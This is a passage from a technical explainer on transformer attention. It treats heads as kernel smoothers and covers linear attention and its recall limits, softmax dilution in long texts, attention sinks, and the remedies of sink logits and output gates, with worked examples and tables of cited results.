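| Layers | Training text | Final loss, random start | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
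| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The gains from a symmetric start are large for the 4-layer models and much smaller for the 12-layer ones. On Jigsaw, a small collection of online comments, the 12-layer model did slightly worse with it. These results don't establish that a large encoder would benefit. The models with a symmetric start lost some of their symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than the others.

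It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from symmetry. Initializing W_K equal to W_Q makes W_QK symmetric, but it also removes all the negative eigenvalues, so every head begins by favouring hidden states that resemble the current one. Initializing W_QK as a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues of both signs would separate the two effects.

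## In what sense is attention a kernel method?

Many papers describe attention as a kernel method, one of a family of techniques from statistics and machine learning that work by comparing pairs of data points. The description fits the formula of a head exactly, and it led to the linear attention layers in several recent language models. But it also suggests things about similarity and smoothness that are false of many heads. For example, a head's score is not, in general, a measure of similarity.

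### Averaging known values

Suppose a hiker wants to estimate the local temperature from two weather stations, one 1 km away that reports 10 degrees and one 2 km away that reports 16. The nearer station should count for more. A kernel is a function K(x, x_j) that sets how much the value at x_j counts in the estimate at x. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x_j|² / 2h²), where the bandwidth h determines how quickly influence fades with distance. With h = 1 km, the kernel values of the two stations are 0.607 and 0.135. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.818 and 0.182, so the estimate is 0.818 × 10 + 0.182 × 16 = 11.1 degrees.

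Nadaraya and Watson both proposed this estimator in 1964. For known values y_1, ..., y_n at the points x_1, ..., x_n, it is

estimate at x = [K(x, x_1) y_1 + ... + K(x, x_n) y_n] / [K(x, x_1) + ... + K(x, x_n)]

Statisticians call it a kernel smoother, because the estimate changes gradually as x moves.

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that an attention head has the same form as a kernel smoother. The kernel is the exponential of the score, K(x_i, x_j) = exp(s_ij), and the known values are the value vectors v_j. The causal mask determines which positions enter the two sums. Dividing each kernel value by their total gives the softmax weights. For position 3 of the small head, the kernel values are 1, 7.389 and 7.389, the known values are 1, −1 and 0, and the smoothed value is −0.405, as before.

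However, little of the statistical setting carries over to attention. A statistician picks a kernel and uses it to estimate the true value at a new point from noisy measurements. In an attention head, training sets both the kernel and the values, and the −0.405 at position 3 is not an estimate of a true value.

### The score and its exponential

Writers on attention use the word "kernel" for two functions. Krishnamurthy's "bilinear similarity kernel" is the score itself. Tsai and colleagues use "kernel" for the exponential of the score. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, where they write this exponential as a function of the query and the key.

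The choice matters because a smoother divides by the sum of its kernel values. If the small head used its scores directly as kernel values, position 3 would still work, with scores of 0, 2 and 2 giving weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. But both scores of position 2 are zero, so its weights would be 0/0. Negative scores can cause a worse problem. Scores of 1 and −0.99 add up to 0.01, so their weights would be 100 and −99. The exponential is always positive, so the sum is never zero and every weight lies between 0 and 1.

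### What a strict kernel must satisfy

In the theory of kernel methods, "kernel" has a narrower meaning. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (Mialon, 2022) gives the standard definition of a positive definite kernel. The kernel must be symmetric, so that K(x, y) = K(y, x), and for any points x_1, ..., x_n and any numbers a_1, ..., a_n, the sum of a_i a_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs must not be negative. Mathematicians also call the second condition positive semidefiniteness, and they call kernels that meet both conditions Mercer kernels.

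Every Mercer kernel K can be written as a dot product, K(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y), where the feature map Φ may have infinitely many entries. A linear method applied to Φ(x) can then draw curved boundaries in the original space without computing Φ. Training problems such as that of the support vector machine, a classic classifier, also become convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

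The small head fails both conditions. K(x_1, x_2) is exp(2) = 7.389, while K(x_2, x_1) is exp(0) = 1. With the numbers 1 and −1 for x_1 and x_2, the sum is 1 − 7.389 − 1 + 1 = −6.389.

Trained heads fail too, and making W_QK symmetric would not rescue them. If the symmetric part of W_QK has an eigenvector u with a negative eigenvalue, then u has a negative score on itself, −c, and a positive score on −u, c. For the points u and −u and the numbers 1 and −1, the sum is 2 exp(−c) − 2 exp(c), which is negative. Every head that O'Desky measured has negative eigenvalues, so none of them has a Mercer kernel on the space of all possible hidden states. (The hidden states that occur in practice fill only part of that space, and may not include both u and −u.)

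The function exp(q·k) is a Mercer kernel on the vectors q and k, meaning that it is symmetric and positive semidefinite. These conditions fail when it is treated as a function of the hidden states, because the head applies W_Q to one state and W_K to the other before taking the dot product. Both conditions hold if W_K equals W_Q.

### What theory survives

Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, worked out how much of kernel theory remains without the two conditions. Their construction has two feature maps, one for the attending position and one for the attended position, and the kernel is the product of the two. In the small head, where queries and keys are single numbers, the Taylor series of the exponential supplies the features:

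exp(qk) = 1 + qk + (qk)²/2 + (qk)³/6 + ...

When the query and key are single numbers q and k, exp(qk) is the dot product of the infinite vector (1, q, q²/√2, q³/√6, ...) and the same vector built from k. In a larger head, the features are products of query entries of every degree. Exponentiating the score therefore turns a dot product over d_head entries into one over infinitely many features.

The representer theorem, a classic result about kernel methods, has a counterpart in this setting. In the classic theorem, the best solution to a kernel learning problem is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training points. Wright and Gonzalez proved a version for problems with a target value for every pair of inputs, under some technical conditions. Their version uses functions from Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles, instead of the Hilbert spaces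 of the classic theory.

The second is a universal approximation theorem: dot products of queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of two inputs on a bounded domain as closely as desired. This is consistent with the rank limit of the previous section because the theorem computes queries and keys with two-layer neural networks instead of single matrices and lets the head dimension grow as large as necessary, so its guarantee does not apply to a head fixed at 64 dimensions. The loss of convexity would matter for support vector machines, but it hardly matters here because training a deep network is already a non-convex problem.

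### Gaussian smoothing with a preference for long keys

Softmax attention is closer to the hiker's Gaussian smoother than it looks. Let q and k stand for a query and a key that have each been divided by the fourth root of d_head, which takes care of the scaling. Expanding the squared distance between them gives |q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2 q·k. Solving for q·k and taking the exponential,

exp(q·k) = exp(−|q − k|²/2) exp(|q|²/2) exp(|k|²/2)

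Softmax divides this by its sum over all visible positions j. The factor exp(|q_i|²/2) is the same in every term, above and below the line, so it cancels. The key factor differs from position to position, so it stays:

A_ij = w_j exp(−|q_i − k_j|²/2) / [w_1 exp(−|q_i − k_1|²/2) + ... + w_i exp(−|q_i − k_i|²/2)], with w_j = exp(|k_j|²/2)

A head is therefore a Gaussian smoother that gives longer keys more weight. In *DiScoFormer*, Ilin, Sushko and Krishna (2026) prove a version of this identity that measures distances between the inputs themselves, which requires the counterpart of W_QK to be symmetric and positive semidefinite. They also note that if all keys have the same length, w_j cancels as well, leaving a pure Gaussian smoother.

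The factor that depends on the key's length can be large. Suppose the head dimension is 64 and the entries of the original keys are independent standard normal variables. The squared length of a key then averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. A key whose squared length is one standard deviation above average gets roughly twice the weight of a key of average squared length at the same distance from the query.

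In the small head, the differences between the weights for position 3 come entirely from the key factor. The query is 1 and the keys are 0, 2 and 2, so all three keys are at distance 1 from the query, and a pure Gaussian smoother would give each position a third of the weight. The key factor is exp(0) = 1 for the first key and exp(2) = 7.389 for the other two, which makes the actual weights 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468.

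Key length accounts for all of the difference between this head's weights only because of how the two matrices are scaled. Rescaling them as in the previous section, with G = 3, changes no score but turns the query into 3 and the keys into 0, 0.667 and 0.667. The second and third keys are now closer to the query than the first. Distance raises their weights relative to the first key's by a factor of 5.9 and length by 1.25, and the product is still 7.389. How the weights divide into nearness and key length depends on the choice of G, so neither factor is a property of the head's behaviour.

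### Does the choice of kernel matter?

If a head is a smoother, other kernels should work in place of the exponential. Tsai and colleagues tried four kernels on German-to-English translation (IWSLT'14) and on predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). They changed only the kernel that compares the content of two positions. They tested each kernel in an asymmetric version, with separate W_Q and W_K, and a symmetric version, with W_Q = W_K. They measured translation with BLEU and prediction with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

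| Kernel | Formula, without scaling | BLEU, asymmetric | BLEU, symmetric | Perplexity, asymmetric | Perplexity, symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | q·k | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| Polynomial | (q·k)² | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential | exp(q·k) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | exp(−\|q − k\|²) | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

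Tsai and colleagues attribute the failure of the linear kernel to its negative values, which fits the arithmetic of 100 and −99 above.

The exponential and Gaussian kernels differ only in the key factor w_j (and a constant that training can absorb), and they perform about equally well. Apparently these models didn't need long keys to count for more, or they produced the same effect in other ways. Ilin and colleagues show that a head can also do the reverse, cancelling the key factor exactly, if each input includes its own squared length as an extra entry.

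Making the scores symmetric hurt performance only slightly, which is more surprising given how often prediction requires asymmetric scores. But the symmetric models had other sources of direction, including the causal mask and, in the WikiText-103 models, the part of the score that handles position, which stayed asymmetric. Tsai and colleagues trained each model from five random starts and reported the test result of the one that did best on validation data, but not the spread across the five. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 BLEU could easily be chance.

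Wright and Gonzalez ran a similar comparison two years later and did report how much scores varied over five runs. On the same translation dataset, the exponential kernel scored 30.41 BLEU, the Gaussian 30.32 and a quadratic kernel 29.56, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.22. On a larger English–French dataset, the Gaussian kernel scored highest at 35.57, followed by the exponential at 35.11 and the quadratic at 34.54.

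Both groups link the advantage of the exponential and Gaussian kernels to their infinitely many features, but the experiments don't isolate that cause. The polynomial kernel of Tsai and colleagues also discards the sign of q·k, so a key pointing directly away from the query gets as much weight as one pointing towards it. It also grows far more slowly than the exponential, which makes it harder for one position to dominate.

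Wright and Gonzalez included one kernel, the distance |q − k| times a learned constant, that reverses the usual smoothing by giving more weight to keys farther from the query. It did badly at translation, scoring 19.45 BLEU on the German–English data, but on a two-class sentiment task it reached 76.78% accuracy, against 76.70% for the standard kernel. At least on an easy task, then, the model can learn queries and keys that place relevant keys far from the query.

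### From a kernel to a running sum

The kernel view has had its largest practical effect on the cost of attention. A softmax head keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions, because each new query needs its own exponential with every key. Suppose a kernel has a finite feature map φ, so that K(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k). The top of the smoother's fraction is then

(φ(q_i)·φ(k_1)) v_1 + ... + (φ(q_i)·φ(k_i)) v_i = [v_1 φ(k_1)^T + ... + v_i φ(k_i)^T] φ(q_i)

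The bracket doesn't contain the query. The model can therefore keep it as a running sum, C_i, and a second one, z_i, for the bottom of the fraction:

C_i = C_{i−1} + v_i φ(k_i)^T

z_i = z_{i−1} + φ(k_i)

r_i = C_i φ(q_i) / (z_i·φ(q_i))

Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced this linear attention in 2020. Its memory has a fixed size, and each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

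Cutting the exponential's Taylor series after its third term gives the small head a finite feature map, φ(u) = (1, u, u²/√2). The key 0 maps to (1, 0, 0), and the two keys equal to 2 each map to (1, 2, 2.828). With the values 1, −1 and 0, the sum of the mapped keys weighted by their values at position 3 is C_3 = (0, −2, −2.828), and their unweighted sum is z_3 = (3, 4, 5.657). The query 1 maps to (1, 1, 0.707). Dividing its dot product with C_3 by its dot product with z_3 gives −4/11 = −0.364, compared with −0.405 for the exact head.

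For a head dimension of 64, the same truncation already needs 2,145 features. The Performer (Choromanski et al., 2021) uses random features instead. It draws vectors ω from a normal distribution and computes exp(ω·q − |q|²/2) for the query and exp(ω·k − |k|²/2) for the key. Both are positive, and the average of their product over all ω is exactly exp(q·k), so averaging over a finite number of draws gives an estimate of exp(q·k).

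The random-feature estimate performs worse than softmax attention even in small models. Badiei Khuzani, Honnaiah and colleagues (2026), in *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers*, trained two-layer classifiers with 256 random features per head. The Performer reached 77.98% on film-review sentiment and 77.51% on detecting duplicate questions, while softmax attention reached 80.50% and 80.05%.

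Most later designs don't approximate the exponential. In the simplest of them, the head returns (q_i·k_1) v_1 + ... + (q_i·k_i) v_i, with no denominator. This uses the linear kernel that failed to converge for Tsai and colleagues, but without the division, a negative score only subtracts a multiple of the corresponding value. The result is no longer a smoother, because its weights can be negative and needn't sum to one.

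It also has trouble keeping its contents apart. Reading out v_j cleanly with a query equal to k_j requires every other key to be perpendicular to k_j, and at most d_head keys can all be perpendicular to each other. Newer layers therefore erase as well as add. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, describe two ways of doing this. A forget gate multiplies the old sum by a number, so that older contents fade. The delta rule first removes some of what the memory currently returns for the new key, then writes the new value:

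C_i = C_{i−1} (I − β_i k_i k_i^T) + β_i v_i k_i^T

If the key has length 1 and β_i = 1, reading with k_i immediately afterwards returns exactly v_i.

### Which language models use it, and what they lose

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists several recent models that combine softmax and linear layers: Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each softmax layer. In the Granite models that Zeng and colleagues studied, four of the 40 layers are softmax layers. The rest are Mamba-2 layers, a closely related type that also keeps a fixed-size memory. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi's technical blog, uses linear attention in three of every four attention layers, as the article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains.

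None of these models relies on linear attention alone, and exact retrieval is the main reason. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, one with softmax attention and four with different linear layers. On most tokens, the losses of the linear models were within 0.04 nats of the softmax model's (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The gap opened where a model could predict a token by looking back:

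| Type of token | Extra loss of linear models, in nats |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary tokens | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Second half of a rare word pair seen earlier in the text | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Rare token seen 512 or more tokens back, after a different token | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Rare token seen 512 or more tokens back, after the same token | 0.52 to 0.85 |

An extra loss of 0.52 to 0.85 nats means the linear models typically gave the correct token a probability 1.7 to 2.3 times lower. All the repeated rare pairs together made up only 1.7% of the text, so this gap barely affects the average loss.

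The difference also appeared in question answering. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a supporting document and checked whether the models gave the new one. When asked the original question, the softmax model did so in 16.4% of cases and the best linear variant, Kimi Delta Attention, in 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

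A fixed-size memory has a limit, but these models were probably not near it. A single DeltaNet layer with as much memory as one language-model layer retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 random pairs when trained directly on a recall task. Lindqvist and Orvieto then repeated sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from long context. Making both changes in only the last fifth of training closed the long-distance gap with an ordinarily trained softmax model on repeated rare pairs, but made general language modelling slightly worse. At least at this scale, then, much of the deficit comes from what a linear layer learns from ordinary text.

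Models that mix linear and softmax layers can avoid most of the loss. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model outperformed full softmax attention in matched comparisons on both short and long contexts.

### Smoothing and looking up

Zeng and colleagues' study of retrieval in the mixed models shows where it is misleading to think of attention as smoothing. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight made-up pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the model off after a given layer, its answers were no better than random guesses until they included layer 19, a softmax layer. From the final position, that layer puts 0.83 of its attention on the requested entry.

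The hiker averages the two readings because both carry information about the temperature at the hiker's location. Averaging would be a mistake for this attention head, because nothing useful lies between "steel" and "wood", and the remaining 0.17 of the weight is at best harmless. The smoother's formula still holds, but the exponential makes one term so large that the head acts as a lookup. Linear attention in its original form fits the kernel formula at least as well as softmax attention does, but it is worse at this kind of lookup.

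Attention also differs from the smoother in where its distances come from. The smoother takes a weather station's distance from the hiker as given, whereas in attention, earlier layers place the query near a particular entry. In Qwen3.5-9B, the three linear layers just before layer 19 determine which entry that layer's query will match. Zeng and colleagues copied the output of those three layers at the final position from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format of the prompt.

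Training a transformer on a task suited to smoothing doesn't make every attention head a smoother. Ilin and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate probability densities from samples, a task for which Gaussian smoothing is the textbook method. Averaged over heads, the attention in its first layer closely matched a Gaussian kernel. But of the eight individual heads they describe, three attended to points at close or middle range, four to points in particular directions, and one to points far away.

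## What does softmax do to the scores?

Softmax gives every visible position some weight, and the weights for each query position add up to one. Because the total is fixed, raising one position's weight lowers the weight left for the others, a good match gets less weight in a longer text, and a head has no direct way to attend to nothing.

### Only differences within a row count

Add the same constant c to all the scores of one query position. Every exponential gains the factor e^c, above and below the line, and the factor cancels:

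exp(s_ij + c) / [exp(s_i1 + c) + ... + exp(s_ii + c)] = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_ii)]

For position 3 of the small head, the scores 0, 2, 2 and the scores 100, 102, 102 give the same weights. The ratio of two weights in a row depends only on the difference between their scores, because A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik). In any row of any head, a score that is 2 higher than another gets 7.4 times the weight.

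Scores from different query positions can't be compared in this way. In the small head, positions 1 and 3 both have a score of 0 on position 1, but the weights are 1 and 0.063.

Some models add a constant vector b_K to every key. This adds the same number, q_i^T b_K, to all of position i's scores, so it cancels in the same way and leaves the weights unchanged, unless a position encoding alters the keys afterwards. A constant vector b_Q added to every query does change the weights, because it adds b_Q^T k_j to each score. This term varies with the attended position j, so it favours some positions whatever the query is.

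### Raising one weight lowers the others

Let a be the column of weights for one query position. If the score on position j rises slightly, the weight on j grows at the rate a_j (1 − a_j), and the weight on any other position k shrinks at the rate a_j a_k. The matrix of all these derivatives is

diag(a) − a a^T

where diag(a) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For position 3 of the small head it is:

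| | Score on 1 rises | Score on 2 rises | Score on 3 rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on 1 | 0.059 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| Weight on 2 | −0.030 | 0.249 | −0.219 |
| Weight on 3 | −0.030 | −0.219 | 0.249 |

Apart from rounding, each column sums to zero because the weights always sum to one, and each row sums to zero because raising all three scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. If the score on position 2 rises by 0.1, its weight rises by about 0.025, while position 3 loses 0.022 and position 1 loses 0.003. These losses are proportional to the weights, so the ratio between the weights on positions 1 and 3 stays the same.

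A weight can therefore fall even when the score for its pair of positions stays the same. If a head gives a name less weight after someone adds a sentence to the text, the name may still match the query as well as before.

The diagonal entries of the softmax Jacobian, a_j (1 − a_j), peak at 0.25 when the weight a_j is 0.5 and approach zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. When one position holds 0.999 of the weight, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, so the gradients used to adjust the scores during training are very small.

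### What the division by √d_head achieves

The scaling factor keeps a new head out of this flat region, as Vaswani and colleagues suspected. Suppose only two positions are visible and their dot products differ by 8, the standard deviation of a dot product between random queries and keys at a head dimension of 64. Without scaling, the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the derivative of either weight with respect to its own dot product is 0.0003. With scaling, the difference is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the derivative is 0.197 / 8 = 0.025, which is about 73 times larger even though scaling divides it by 8.

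A trained head can undo the scaling by making W_Q eight times larger, so the factor doesn't restrict the patterns a head can produce. It affects where training starts and how quickly the scores change.

The divisor is also called the temperature, T. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as it shrinks. The derivative of any one weight with respect to any one dot product is at most 1/(4T). They give the same limit for the whole matrix of derivatives, meaning the furthest the weights can move per unit of change in the dot products. That limit is too low by a factor of two, since two positions with weights of 0.5 each already reach 1/(2T). The dependence on 1/T is correct, though, and their measurements on the smallest GPT-2 showed it at temperatures below 0.1. From T = 1 upwards, the sensitivity was about a hundred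 times lower. A standard GPT-2 head has a temperature of 8 by their definition, so the instability they warn about occurs at much lower temperatures than the usual one.

### Longer texts need larger leads

Suppose one position's score leads n − 1 equal rivals by an amount m. Its weight is e^m / (e^m + n − 1). For a weight of 0.9, the lead must be

m = ln(9(n − 1))

The table shows this lead for several text lengths. It also shows what happens to a head whose lead stays at 6.8, which is enough for 100 positions.

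| Visible positions | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 | Weight if the lead stays at 6.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.47 |
| 131,072 | 14.0 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.0009 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the length, but if the lead stays fixed, the token's weight soon becomes negligible. In practice, the competing scores also vary. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the lead over their mean must be about 2 larger than if they were all equal, because the few highest scores dominate the sum.

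Scores can't grow without limit in a trained model. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that if they stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the text's length, n tokens, grows. The same holds if another positive function replaces the exponential, as long as it doesn't depend on n. How soon this matters depends on the bounds. If scores can range from −5 to 5, one position can have a weight of 0.9 with up to about 2,400 other positions in the text. With a range of −10 to 10, it can do so with up to about 54 million. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a related proof by Veličković and colleagues, in which the finite vocabulary limits the spread of the scores, so attention to the whole text must eventually lose its sharpness.

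Researchers have studied this loss more in theory than by direct measurement. Mudarisov and colleagues ran chapters of *War and Peace* through GPT-2 and measured how well the N positions with the most weight stand apart from the rest. They scaled each position's embedding by its weight, summed the top N, and counted how many of the top N lay closer to that sum than any position outside the top N did. The share fell until N was about 16 and then levelled off between 70% and 85%. But this measure uses embeddings instead of the value vectors that a head adds up, and GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, which is short for a test of long texts. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the share of heads that concentrate on the first token of a text tends to fall as the text gets longer, as we would expect from dilution.

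One proposed remedy, Scalable-Softmax, multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the text length n. In its simplest form, a lead of m in score then multiplies a weight by n^m instead of e^m. A position that leads every other by 2 gets a weight of 0.99 in a text of 100 positions, and more in longer texts.

### Heads that have nothing to read

A head that attends to the opening bracket of a pair has no target in most sentences, but softmax still makes its weights add up to one. A query of zero doesn't turn the head off, because it only spreads the weight evenly.

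Trained models usually put the unwanted weight on a position with a short value vector, which Xiao and colleagues named an attention sink in 2023. We can give the small head a sink by putting a marker with the hidden state (3, 3) in front of the text. The marker's value is 3 − 3 = 0 and its key is 6. The last position, whose query is 1, now has scores of 6, 0, 2 and 2. The marker gets 96% of the weight, and the head's output shrinks from (−0.405, 0) to (−0.015, 0).

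Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In their example, the beginning token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, found sinks in several model families, including BERT, where separator tokens attract the weight, and image models, where patches of plain background do. In chatbots and similar models, the usual sink is the first token. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in the Llama 3.1 models that give the first token an average weight above 0.8, and found that it was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

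*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the value vector at the first position, the sink, with a typical value vector in the same head. Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the sink's median length was 0.05 to 0.30 of the typical length. Because the sink gets so much weight, it can still contribute about as much to the head's output as all the other positions combined. For example, if a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a sink with relative length 0.1, the sink contributes 0.09 of a typical value's length, while the other positions together can contribute about 0.1.

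Their other results suggest that this remainder matters. They measured each position's contribution to a head's output by multiplying its weight by the length of its value. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sink was most often the largest contributor in about 60% of heads, though in most heads of Llama 2 7B no single position stood out in this way. The sink's value also tends to point slightly away from the others, with a median cosine of −0.1 to −0.2. Attending to a sink therefore writes almost nothing, but it also subtracts a little of what the other values have in common.

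### A task that makes a sink unavoidable

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that at least one kind of task requires sinks, so a better training procedure would not avoid them for that task.

Each text in the task starts with a beginning marker, one later position carries a trigger, and the other positions hold random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the marker, including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. According to the theorem, as a single softmax head's worst-case error approaches zero, its weight on the marker approaches one at every position without a trigger.

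The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a nearly perfect head gives a fixed share of its weight to ordinary tokens at some position where it should output zero. Their values can't simply cancel, because the head must also output zero on shorter versions of the text, where the cancelling partners are missing. So the value matrix must shrink those tokens to almost nothing. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger. Two texts that differ only in one of the shrunken tokens would then get almost the same output there, although their correct averages differ. (The token may also change the weight on the trigger, but this moves the output along only one direction, and the proof picks two tokens that differ along another.)

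ReLU attention replaces the exponential with max(0, score) and divides by the number of positions after the marker, so its weights needn't add up to one. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head whose scores are positive at the trigger and zero elsewhere. This head solves the task exactly and puts no weight on the marker. Among small trained models, only the softmax versions developed sinks on texts of 16 tokens.

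The theorem is strong evidence that the fixed total is a cause of sinks, but it doesn't explain how common they are. For a model with several layers, it guarantees a sink in only one layer, at one position. A trained softmax model with four layers of four heads had a head without a sink. The models in the proofs also have only attention, with no residual stream or feed-forward networks, although the larger trained models had residual connections.

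### How a first token becomes a sink

For a position to work as a sink in every text, its key must score highly with queries whatever token is there. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models produce such keys.

It begins with massive activations, a few entries of a hidden state that grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network of the second layer writes them, and they stay in the residual stream until the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The first token is especially prone to massive activations. It can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. When Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in first position, more than 98% developed massive activations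 in each of seven models.

Normalisation then nearly removes the differences between these tokens. The model rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before passing it to a head. For example, the states (1000, 3, −2, 1) and (1000, −4, 5, 2) differ in three of their four entries. Rescaled to length 2, they become about (2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.008, 0.010, 0.004), which are nearly identical. The key matrix therefore maps both to almost the same key, and training can adjust a head's queries to match that key.

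Sink keys get high scores because of their direction. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first token's keys have much smaller norms than other tokens' keys but form smaller angles with the queries.

To separate causes from side effects, Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one thing at a time. These are some of the results:

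| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Output gate that depends on the hidden state | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Output gate with fixed learned values | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
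| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Massive activations are evidently one way to build a sink but not required, since two changes made them much smaller and left the sinks in place. Head dimension matters much more for sinks. A key of only 8 numbers leaves little room to separate the sink's key from all the others, although the small heads also made the model worse overall.

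### Giving heads a way to abstain

The most direct remedy changes the denominator. Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to it, so that the weights can add up to less than one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models go a step further and learn a number b for each head, called a sink logit:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / [exp(b) + exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_ii)]

This is equivalent to adding a position with a score of b and a value of zero. With b = 4, position 3 of the small head would give its three real positions a total weight of 0.22 and write (−0.091, 0). With a sink logit, softmax is also no longer shift-invariant in the real scores. Adding a constant to all of them changes the weights, because b stays fixed. A head can therefore write almost nothing when all its scores are low, even if no key matches the query.

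Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models with and without a sink logit. At 350 million parameters, the standard model gave the first position 11% of its weight, and the value there was 0.36 times the usual length. With a sink logit, the first position was like any other, with 0.7% of the weight and a value 1.01 times the usual length. The extra position received 53% of the weight.

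Prediction improved only slightly. The loss fell by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and by 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million it fell by 0.0103 on average, but the three training runs varied too much to conclude much from this (0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026). Wang suggests that sinks form more effectively in larger models without being built in, so these models gain less from a built-in one.

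In gpt-oss-20b, the sink logit takes 48% of the attention weight in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 34% in layers that attend to the whole text. Six of the twelve full-text layers still give the first position 9% to 17% of the weight, but the value vector there is at least as long as usual, so the heads seem to be using its content.

A second remedy leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's result by a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute the gate from the hidden state at the query position:

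gated r_i = r_i ⊙ σ(W_G x_i)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, W_G is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate near zero silences the head at that position, wherever its weights are. Qiu and colleagues tested many variants in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token:

| Gate | Average weight on the first token | Perplexity |
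| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per entry | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row is the most telling one. A gate that can only halve the output leaves the sink almost untouched, which is what one would expect if sinks exist to switch heads off. A gate on the values helps less because it depends on the attended position, while the need to abstain depends on the query. The experiments by Sun and colleagues agree: a gate that responds to the hidden state cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%, and a fixed gate barely changed it. (The two studies start from nearly the same number by coincidence,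 since one counts heads and the other averages weights.)

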